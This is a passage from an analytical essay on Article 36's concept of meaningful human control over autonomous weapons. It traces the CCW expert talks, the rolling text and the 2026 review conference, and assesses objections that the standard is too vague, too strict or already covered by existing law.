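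The campaign drew its people and structure from the earlier coalitions. Wareham had worked on both the landmine and cluster munition treaties, and Steve Goose of Human Rights Watch still chaired the merged coalition. A small committee made the decisions, any NGO that supported the ban could join, and all members made the same simple demand. Unlike the earlier coalitions, the campaigners had no unexploded munitions or victims to count, so they had to argue from what the weapons would probably do. Their best precedent was the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, which banned a weapon pre-emptively.

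They also disagreed a little about which argument to put first. The campaign's list of concerns began with the claim that robots would lack the judgement to tell soldiers from civilians or to weigh proportionality, and so would not meet the law's requirements. Article 36 had advised against relying too heavily on what robots could or could not do, because such claims weaken as machines improve. It had also wanted the debate to cover simple systems as well as sophisticated ones, and non-lethal force as well as lethal force. Governments ignored its advice about non-lethal force from the start and put the word "lethal" into the name of the subject.

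### Why the CCW?

The UN Human Rights Council was the first UN body to take up the matter, through a May 2013 report by Christof Heyns, its investigator on unlawful killings. Later that year, the parties to the CCW asked their chairperson to convene an informal meeting of experts on "lethal autonomous weapons systems", according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The subject has remained with the CCW since.

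Nash and Moyes had called the CCW part of the problem only a year before, but there were reasons to try it. The forum had once done what the campaign wanted, when it adopted the protocol on blinding lasers. Its members include the states most likely to build autonomous weapons, and a ban on a weapon that hardly exists yet means little if only countries with no plans to build it sign up. No government had offered to host separate talks either, as Norway had done for cluster munitions. The drawback was that each of the likely builders had a veto. Nash wanted states to be able to vote when a few of them blocked a text, but he was not sure that reform could fix the struggling disarmament forums. He told UNA-UK in 2014 that, in the end, their member states had to engage more constructively.

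### What Nash told the experts

The informal meeting took place in Geneva in May 2014. Nash had asked for a treaty on 13 May, and two days later he gave more of the reasoning behind it, in *Remarks to the CCW on autonomous weapons systems, 15 May 2014*. (The date line on Article 36's web page says 2015, which is a mistake.)

Nash began with the point that humanitarian law puts its obligations on human commanders, so commanders have to judge whether an attack is lawful. He told delegates to be wary of any discussion implying that weapons make such decisions. He was more careful here than in his press release the year before.

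Commanders must also make these judgements for each individual attack. Nash said that new weapons might affect how they do this, but that a human would always have to make the legal determination, and that this should be explicit in law. So far the argument rests only on existing law. A government could accept all of it and still disagree about how much one judgement may cover.

Nash then said it was not enough to ask whether people could use these weapons while following the rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions, because broader principles of humanity lie behind those rules. He agreed with delegates who had raised the Martens clause, a passage that has appeared in treaties on the laws of war since 1899 and keeps people under the protection of "the principles of humanity" where no specific rule covers their case. He took these principles to require "deliberative moral reasoning,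 by human beings, over individual attacks".

This is the weakest part of the argument, and Nash seems to have known it, because he said only that the principles "can be seen to" require such reasoning. Someone who reads the Martens clause as a reminder that customary law still applies will not think it bans a class of weapons.

He concluded that states should prohibit both weapons that do not allow meaningful human control and attacks carried out without it. The first prohibition would not ban a sensor-fuzed shell, since the shell allows such control, but the second would forbid a commander to fire it at a road he knows nothing about.

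Nash said that a new legal instrument seemed necessary "to make this explicit". This gave opponents an argument, because a government can say that it does not need a treaty that only spells out what the law already requires. If the treaty would add something, as the appeal to humanity suggests, its supporters have to say what is new and why states should accept it. Nash did not distinguish between restating the law and adding to it, and diplomats were still arguing over the same point in the last days of the 2026 conference.

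Nash was pleased with how delegates received the phrase. In the UNA-UK interview, he said that they had referred to meaningful human control many times and that it appeared in the chair's report. He was not a neutral witness, but he did not treat the phrase's popularity as agreement, since he also wanted more expert meetings to explore what it meant in practice. The phrase probably spread easily because governments could use it without saying how much control they meant.

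Nash also predicted in the interview that NGO coalitions would deliver bans on nuclear weapons and killer robots. He was right about nuclear weapons. In 2017 a UN conference voted to adopt a treaty banning them, with the nuclear-armed states absent. That year Nash returned home to New Zealand, and the CCW's parties moved their talks on autonomous weapons from informal meetings to a formal Group of Governmental Experts, which works by consensus.

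### A different ban

After Nash left, Article 36 changed what it wanted states to prohibit. A ban on "fully autonomous weapons" had turned out to be awkward, because a government could define them, as Britain did, as machines that nobody was building. By 2021 Article 36 was proposing a treaty that covered all autonomous weapons, however simple. The treaty would ban systems that target people and any that their users cannot meaningfully control. The rest would remain lawful, but users would have to keep control of them, for example by limiting the types of target and the area and duration of use.

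This proposal would let navies keep anti-missile guns and armies keep sensor-fuzed shells, within limits. It would ban a sentry gun that fires at anything with the heat and shape of a human body, even if the gun guarded a small fenced area that an officer had just inspected. The 2013 requirements alone might have allowed such a gun, because the officer knows the ground, switches the gun on and answers for the result. But heat readings don't distinguish a soldier who is surrendering from one who is fighting. Article 36 also objected on moral grounds to machines that use sensor readings to select which people to kill.

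So the moral objection of 2013 became a separate rule, and meaningful human control no longer had to address every concern. A ban on targeting people is easier to state than a standard of control, and breaches are easier to recognise. But it doesn't protect everybody, since a weapon that targets vehicles will kill the people inside them. In 2021 the ICRC recommended a similar combination to governments, with bans on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those used against people, and restrictions on all others.

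### The rolling text

In 2023 the CCW's parties told the expert group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), by the monitoring project Automated Decision Research, quotes the mandate. The mandate's last four words allowed governments to take part without accepting that a treaty would follow. From 2024 the group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, put the elements into a draft that became known as the rolling text, which he kept revising. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* includes versions from November 2024 and May 2025, and revisions of single parts made during the sessions. In January 2026 in den Bosch also presented the latest changes to NGOs and to states outside the CCW in an online consultation, which Acheson (2026) described in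 *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*.

The rolling text used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control" instead of the campaigners' "meaningful human control". A March 2026 Reuters report, carried by ThePrint, highlighted this as one of the draft's proposed measures. The wording looks like a compromise between the campaigners' term, "control", and the language of the US Department of Defense, which had issued a directive in November 2012 calling for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Article 36 criticised the directive at the time for leaving the way open to autonomous weapons.

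The campaign, now called Stop Killer Robots, tolerated the compromise. It kept using the term "meaningful human control" in its own statements, but in *Statement on Box V*, delivered in March 2026, it asked states to keep every element of the rolling text that helped to ensure such control. It particularly welcomed a paragraph on helping users understand how a system functions. Article 36 had asked for something similar in 2013, when it said that the people planning an attack must know what the weapon will do.

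Support for starting negotiations grew while the text was being revised. In September 2025 Brazil told the expert group, on behalf of 42 countries, that the text was a sufficient basis for negotiating an instrument. A year later more than 70 states took that view.

The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026. Aurel Sari's *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) called it a significant diplomatic breakthrough because states had agreed on a set of elements by consensus. They had also agreed on how to describe the weapons under discussion. Paragraph 25 describes a combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target, resulting in loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

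Like the definition Moyes proposed in 2016, this one identifies the weapon by what the human does not do. But "intervention" is a much lower threshold than meaningful control. The man in Article 36's example, who presses a button whenever a light comes on, does intervene, so a system that waits for him would seem to fall outside the definition. A system that can injure people but not kill them seems to fall outside it as well.

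Sari worried that the definition might cover too much. Earlier drafts had referred to "functionally integrated" components, which left out equipment that a weapon can operate without, such as a weather station that sends data to a missile battery. The chair maintained that the new words, "operating together", meant the same, but Sari doubted it. In a network of sensors and launchers, the device that finds the target may change from one attack to the next, so any device that could contribute might count as part of the weapon and need a legal review.

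*US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* (Yu, 2026) relayed a press account, based on anonymous sources, that American and Russian diplomats had revised the report's text intensively during the last 15 hours and removed the requirement that the weapons operate in a "predictable and reliable" way. *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나*, in the South Korean weekly 한겨레21 (2026), likewise reported that language on human control and protection had disappeared. If so, this was a serious loss for Article 36, because predictable and reliable technology was the first of Moyes's four elements, and Nash had said in his 2014 speech that the predictability of an attack's effects was important to any legal review. Even so, Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) judged the report a sufficient foundation for negotiations, though it did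 not fully reflect the progress states had made.

### The review conference of November 2026

The CCW's review conference, which met in Geneva from 16 November until the early hours of the 21st, had to decide whether to negotiate. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) had proposed launching negotiations, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report.

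On 22 October, 50 states led by Ireland, including France, Germany and Italy, called for an expert group to meet for 25 days in 2027 and deliver a draft protocol that year. These details come from Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report. Britain, which has said since 2013 that existing law is enough, did not join the call. The United States preferred to let each state impose its own controls in line with humanitarian law. Russia and Israel also opposed binding rules.

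The opponents were heavily outnumbered. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's own count halfway through the conference. Reuters put the number at about 100 in *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (The Straits Times, 2026). The CCW has 128 parties. In the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament and decides by vote, more than 150 states supported resolutions on autonomous weapons in 2023, 2024 and 2025. Those votes are weaker evidence of support for a treaty, because a state can vote for a resolution without wanting to be legally bound.

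*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold 2026) gives the most detailed account of how the text changed during the week. Løvold works for Lex International, which advocates a treaty, and he blames both countries. Russia held up the agenda on Monday. A clear majority then backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states wanted to finish within a year. By Thursday evening, the operative words were all in square brackets, which mark text that is not agreed, and "consider and formulate" had been added as an alternative to "negotiate".

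Delegates also argued about the instrument's purpose. Under one draft sentence, it would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law, adding new rules only "where necessary". Nash's speech had contained the same ambiguity, which by now favoured the states that wanted no new rules.

The supporters of a treaty made most of their concessions overnight. In place of a "protocol", they accepted an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions, and then just "an instrument". At about two in the morning the draft still included the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and they were gone by half past three.

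Countries agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" over the next two years, and have not decided whether it will be binding. The conference president, the Swiss diplomat Julien Thoeni, confirmed in AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate". He expected the process to work out which weapons humanitarian law forbids and which ones states can regulate instead. Article 36 also divided systems into banned and regulated ones, but it wanted a new rule against targeting people, whereas Thoeni would base the division on existing law.

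Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a significant achievement but admitted that the glass could be half full or half empty. Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate". Løvold concluded that serious states would have to pursue rules elsewhere, as did the Future of Life Institute, an American NGO concerned with the risks of advanced technology, in *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026). Nash had argued in 2006 that a clear breakdown was better than a vague mandate for more talks, but the treaty's supporters in Geneva chose the mandate. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, whose country had proposed the negotiations, said on the last day that "we cannot leave the table with empty hands".

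## What are the strongest objections, and how well are they answered?

Some critics of meaningful human control find the phrase too vague to bind anybody, while others think any precise version would outlaw weapons that armies have used for decades. The American government considers the standard unnecessary. One standard can hardly be both too vague and too strict, so the first two objections must apply to different versions of the idea. Which of them applies to Article 36 depends on the version it defended.

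### Control over what?

UNIDIR raised the problem of vagueness in 2014, more to list the work still to be done than to attack the idea. People were already using "meaningful human control" to mean control over weapon systems, over their "critical functions" or over individual attacks, and each meaning leads to a different rule. UNIDIR also called "meaningful" an inherently subjective word. Some people think operators have control only if they monitor the weapon and make every critical decision. Others think designers provide enough control by building a weapon that works reliably.

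Article 36 could easily answer the question of what people must control, since it had specified individual attacks from the start. The charge of subjectivity is harder to answer. UNIDIR itself defended the term by noting that the law of war already relies on terms its treaties do not define, such as "unnecessary suffering". The comparison is only partly helpful, because lawyers can interpret the older terms using military manuals and long practice, whereas governments have argued about "meaningful human control" for little more than a decade, and some of them wanted to keep it loose. Roff and Moyes (2016) accepted this openness and described the concept as "a space for discussion and negotiation". That is a reasonable description of a topic for diplomatic talks, but nobody can prosecute a commander for breaching a standard that is still being negotiated.

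The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), in its 18 December version, is the best evidence that meaningful human control can be made specific. Under this text, states should limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements to ensure "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The weapon should not be able to change its mission significantly without human intervention, for instance by learning as it goes. People should be able to deactivate it in time, or it should disable itself. A human should assess the legal obligations. Article 36 had asked for most of this between 2013 and 2016.

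The text still falls short of what Article 36 asked for. It says that states "should" take these measures, and it ties judgement to the weapon's use and effects without requiring someone to exercise it afresh for each attack. Human Rights Watch pointed out in January 2026 that the text also calls for control without prohibiting weapons that inherently lack it. It objected, too, that the chair had deleted a requirement for effects to be "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable". It said the characterisation was more important than the specific term.

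Article 36 seems to have reached the same view. Moyes complained in 2022 that Britain's phrase, "context-appropriate human involvement", could mean almost anything. Two years later, in comments on a UN draft, Article 36 (2024) put nearly the same words in brackets after "meaningful human control", as an equivalent. The British policy set no limits on area or duration, which may explain the apparent inconsistency. In early 2025, Article 36 (2025) told diplomats that the UN text reflected several of the core elements it wanted, though they needed refining.

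A list of measures doesn't stop governments from disagreeing about what the words commit them to. At the expert group's last session, the chair changed the phrase to "control and human judgment". The automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), records Israel welcoming the change because the old word order invited people to read it as continuous human control. According to another United Nations transcript, Turkey then stated for the record that the new phrase set no standard beyond existing law. Turkey was referring to the text of the final report, so the Korean press account that language on human control had disappeared seems too strong. The vagueness objection is therefore right about the phrase on its own, but much weaker if a mandatory list of limits is attached. Governments have not settled whether the list is mandatory.

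### Weapons that nobody wants to ban

A precise standard, by contrast, risks banning too much. In May 2014 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control proposed that a commander must have "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area, time to deliberate, and a way to call off the attack quickly. Two months later Scharre, in *Autonomy, “Killer Robots,” and Human Control in the Use of Force*, replied that a strict reading would ban virtually every weapon since the catapult. Nobody can recall a stone in flight, and gunners have never had a complete view of where their shells will land.

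Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, started instead from what soldiers already do. They wrote for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think-tank, and proposed a test with three parts:

- the operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon
- they know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that their action is lawful
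- designers and testers have made the weapon controllable, and the operators have the training to use it

One of their examples is a fighter pilot who fires a homing missile at an aircraft beyond visual range. The pilot has a few seconds to decide and knows only what sensors and computers report. After launch, a computer on the missile guides it to the target. The pilot would fail the committee's standard but passes this one, because he understands what the missile will do and has enough information to judge whether he may fire it. At least 30 countries own defensive systems that shoot down incoming rockets and missiles under human supervision, and the crews of those systems pass for the same reason.

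Article 36's position holds up fairly well against this objection. Horowitz and Scharre themselves preferred Article 36's demand for "adequate" information to the committee's "full" awareness. In a 2026 article, Nathan Wood of Hamburg University of Technology renews the objection and aims it directly at Article 36. He calls control over individual attacks a "ban in disguise" that would rule out anti-missile systems, and perhaps any munition that splits into several warheads. But he takes the requirement to mean direct control of each strike. Article 36 allowed one attack to include several target objects, and its three requirements don't oblige anyone to watch a weapon until impact. Wood's charge fits Human Rights Watch better, since he can quote its 2016 assertion that only a ban could effectively guarantee such control.

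Strict wordings keep coming up. In September 2026 delegates discussed a proposal that people should be able to give effect to their judgement "throughout the operation of the system". Singapore objected that an air defence system may have only seconds to respond. A crew that can switch the system off arguably meets the requirement, but the wording should make clear whether that is enough.

Horowitz and Scharre did not decide whether control belongs with the general who sets the rules of engagement, the officer who orders a particular attack or the engineer who designs the weapon, and that question matters more than the ones they settled. The answer makes little difference for the pilot's missile but a great deal for Israel's Harpy, which can fly over an area for hours looking for enemy radars to destroy. The officer who launches it may be well informed at the time, but by the sixth hour somebody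 may have parked a mobile radar beside a hospital. The Harpy passes the test if the officer's judgement at launch covers the whole flight, but it probably fails if each attack needs its own judgement.

Scharre regards such weapons as different in kind, because a machine picks the specific target and nobody can intervene. He also noticed that they were rare. In the 1990s the US Navy withdrew an anti-ship missile that searched for its own targets. Officers told him they had no idea where to fire it unless they knew roughly where the Soviet ships were. So commanders had their own reasons for wanting the information Article 36 said they must have.

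### Does existing law already cover it?

Horowitz and Scharre ask what problem would remain for another rule to solve if a future weapon could comply with the rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions. They distinguish people who see meaningful human control as a way of obeying the law from those who want a new principle that would forbid some weapons even if they complied with existing law. Article 36 has argued for both positions, which need different defences.

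The United States has long held that existing law is enough. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), a post by Gerald Mako and Aasim Al-Thani for West Point's law of war centre, explains the reasoning. The American standard is "appropriate levels of human judgment", and the appropriate level varies with the situation. A system defending against drones in a high-threat area may need less human input than a munition loitering over a city. In March 2026 the American delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care". It argues that the law already requires judgement wherever it matters, that commanders remain accountable, and that fixed standards would handicap armies whose enemies ignore them.

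That last warning would also be an objection to most of the law of war, so it is weak. The objection to fixed thresholds does not apply, because neither Article 36 nor the rolling text specifies a maximum number of hours or square kilometres. The claim that the law already requires judgement is much stronger. Its weakness is that governments disagree about what the law requires.

According to the September transcript, the ICRC told the United Nations meeting that existing law requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon directly. It considered the measures in the draft, such as limits on targets, time and area, necessary for every autonomous weapon, though the details would vary. Canada, interpreting the same body of law, said that it did not regard the measures as existing or cumulative obligations. An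 officer who asked whether he had to limit the area his weapon searched would get one answer from the ICRC and possibly another from Canada, so a treaty that only clarified the law would still add something. The chair had reason to treat the phrase as more than a restatement of existing law. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* explains that in the December 2025 revision he moved it from the part of the text on existing obligations to the part on rules specific to autonomous weapons.

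Accountability is another gap. Horowitz and Scharre imagine a weapon that is lawful when it works properly but malfunctions and strikes a target nobody chose. They cite a case from 2003, when American Patriot air defence systems shot down two friendly aircraft and killed the pilots. Scharre considers the operators' incomplete understanding of the system a major factor. The principle that commanders remain responsible is correct, but it is hard to blame a person for something he could not have foreseen. A duty to understand the weapon beforehand would give investigators a clearer fault to look for.

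UNIDIR considered a rival standard that would judge a weapon only by how predictably it complies with the law, regardless of human control. In principle, engineers could test this before deployment and compare the results with the record of human soldiers. If machines did better, this would be a powerful argument for using them. But UNIDIR doubted that tests would match the conditions of battle, or that cheaper copies would perform as well as the original. It also pointed out that software needs to use data as a proxy for legal categories. For example, a program might consistently treat every male between 15 and 45 as a combatant.

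The case for a new principle is harder to make. Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, oppose autonomous weapons even on the assumption that they follow the rules on the conduct of hostilities better than people do. This is the right case to argue about, because opponents cannot rely on machines always being clumsy. It also means confronting the possibility that rejecting these weapons could mean more civilian deaths, which Article 36 acknowledged only briefly. Governments can refuse to accept that risk without contradicting themselves, and nothing in existing law requires them to accept it.

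Requiring human control could also put an army at a disadvantage, because an enemy may jam the radio link between a weapon and its operators, or fight with machines that react faster than people. A weapon cut off from its operators can still strike targets that a person selected before launch, as a cruise missile does. But under Article 36's standard, it could search for new targets only briefly and in a small, well-understood area. Supporters of the standard have to justify this loss of capability and cannot just say that good armies want control anyway.

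### A person who only approves

Mako and Al-Thani, who otherwise explain the American position with some sympathy, think human judgement can weaken under pressure. They cite Lavender, a system that generated tens of thousands of potential human targets for the Israeli army in Gaza. Operators reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike. Lavender is not an autonomous weapon, since people approved the attacks, but if the account is right, those people were close to Article 36's imaginary man who presses a button when a light comes on.

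The concept of meaningful human control covers weapons that need only "nominal human input" better than the diplomacy has. Article 36 supported a 2024 draft that extended the description of autonomous weapons to include them, and called for vigilance against bad-faith loopholes. The definition that the expert group adopted in 2026 probably excludes such weapons.

Wood argues that people have been worrying about the wrong systems. He calls a weapon "will-extending" if a person decides what to destroy, understands the weapon's limits and sets its area, timing and target parameters accordingly. For example, an officer might send one to destroy every armoured vehicle in a particular grid square. The officer has chosen what to attack, even though nobody supervises the flight. Wood considers "will-offloading" systems, such as software that recommends targets, more dangerous because a tired analyst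 may accept a recommendation without thinking. The distinction is useful, and it explains why a person in the loop may have less control than someone who plans an attack carefully and then leaves the weapon to carry it out.

Wood stretches it too far, though. In one of his examples, a soldier deploys an anti-tank weapon at night, knowing that it may mistake a bulldozer for a tank. Wood says the weapon was still under meaningful human control even if it makes that mistake. He says the same of a person who fires a gun blindly into the air. "Meaningful" then excludes hardly anything, and the protection of civilians depends entirely on other rules. The two kinds of system can also work together. For example, the officer may have picked that grid square because software recommended it.

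Seumas Miller takes a stricter position in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)* (2025). He would prohibit weapons that leave humans out of the loop and permit some human-supervised weapons under restrictive conditions. But supervision, like approval, can become a formality if the machine is quick and usually right.

A more flexible arrangement would match the degree of control to the weapon and its surroundings. By default a person would choose each target, perhaps from a machine's suggestions, and states would agree on exceptions. For a system that only defends against missiles, a person might only need to supervise it and be able to stop it. For a planned strike on a known target, a person might only need to confirm that nothing relevant had changed. This would allow the ship's gun while keeping strict control over a weapon that roams for hours, and it answers the American complaint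 about uniform standards. But states would have to agree on every exception, in a forum where they have struggled to agree on wording.

In *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons*, the journalist and researcher Holland Michel (2026) proposes replacing "meaningful" control with "mindful" control. He finds "meaningful" too passive, because an army can have a responsible chain of command and an off switch without anyone paying attention. Mindful control would require a user who is present, undistracted and aware of his own biases. An interface could, for example, require him to check other sources for civilians near the target before approving an attack. Toby Drinkall of the Oxford Internet Institute has similarly suggested "meaningful human deliberation".

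Holland Michel identifies a weakness, and his standard of mindfulness could help investigators decide whether an operator had been negligent, but it would be a worse legal threshold than the phrase it replaces. An inspector can check a time limit far more easily than a state of mind, though Holland Michel calls mindfulness measurable. Attention at the moment of launch also does little if the weapon is still searching six hours later. The ICRC's formula of control over the effects of a specific attack is less memorable but more useful, because it allows people to exercise control through planning while recognizing that planning isn't always enough.

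### Do bans reach the states that matter?

Critics also object to the humanitarian approach that Nash brought from his work on cluster munitions. They say that banning one weapon makes the others look respectable, and that a ban binds only governments that were willing to give the weapon up.

The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions is an awkward example for Nash and Article 36. Its exemption for certain sensor-guided munitions covers the SMArt 155 shell, which carries two submunitions. Nash helped to win a treaty that allowed some weapons partly because they found their own targets, and five years later Article 36 was asking whether people could control the same shell.

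Campaigners can reply that they have to begin somewhere, and that each ban gives them a principle to use again. Once a government has agreed that scattering explosives over a wide area near civilians is unacceptable, it is harder for it to justify using a large bomb in the same street. Nash did go on to work against explosive weapons in towns, so at least in his case the ban did not legitimise the weapons it left out. Governments may not have followed the same logic, and the exemption shows that they can also use a treaty to permit weapons they want to keep.

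Recent events support the second criticism. The United States, which supplied Ukraine with cluster munitions, had never joined the treaty. Lithuania had, but it withdrew in 2025 because its government wanted the option of using them to defend the country. The stigma failed where it was most needed, among states that expected to fight a stronger enemy. It has not vanished, since new members have joined the treaty. *Key Developments in Humanitarian Disarmament* (Fruet, 2026) also reports that states met in Laos this autumn to discuss the weapons. But cluster munitions are an old technology with substitutes, and governments that think autonomous weapons will decide their next war have a much stronger reason to stay out of a treaty or leave one.

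Another weakness of the comparison with cluster munitions is that the use of an autonomous weapon is harder to prove. Nash's earlier campaign could count the dead and show the unexploded bomblets, which identified the weapon. By September 2026 Panama's delegate was saying that armies already used autonomous weapons, but the wreckage of a drone may not show whether a person or a program chose the target, and the army that used it has little reason to tell.

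Meaningful human control is a detailed restriction, and Nash himself identified the problem with such restrictions in 2006, when he preferred a ban on cluster munitions because outsiders can hardly verify whether soldiers follow detailed rules. Nobody outside an army can easily see how much a commander knew before an attack, or whether a weapon that was out of contact stopped searching when its time ran out. UNIDIR wondered whether armies would simply reactivate a weapon at the end of each permitted period. The rolling text would have states investigate incidents through their own internal mechanisms, which would not help outsiders verify compliance. Article 36's later proposal to ban weapons that target people is the best answer so far, because an inspector could examine a weapon's target profiles without reconstructing what its user was thinking. Human Rights Watch asked the expert group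 to add that prohibition in January 2026. For the weapons that would remain lawful, nobody has yet shown how outsiders could check that the people using them were in control.
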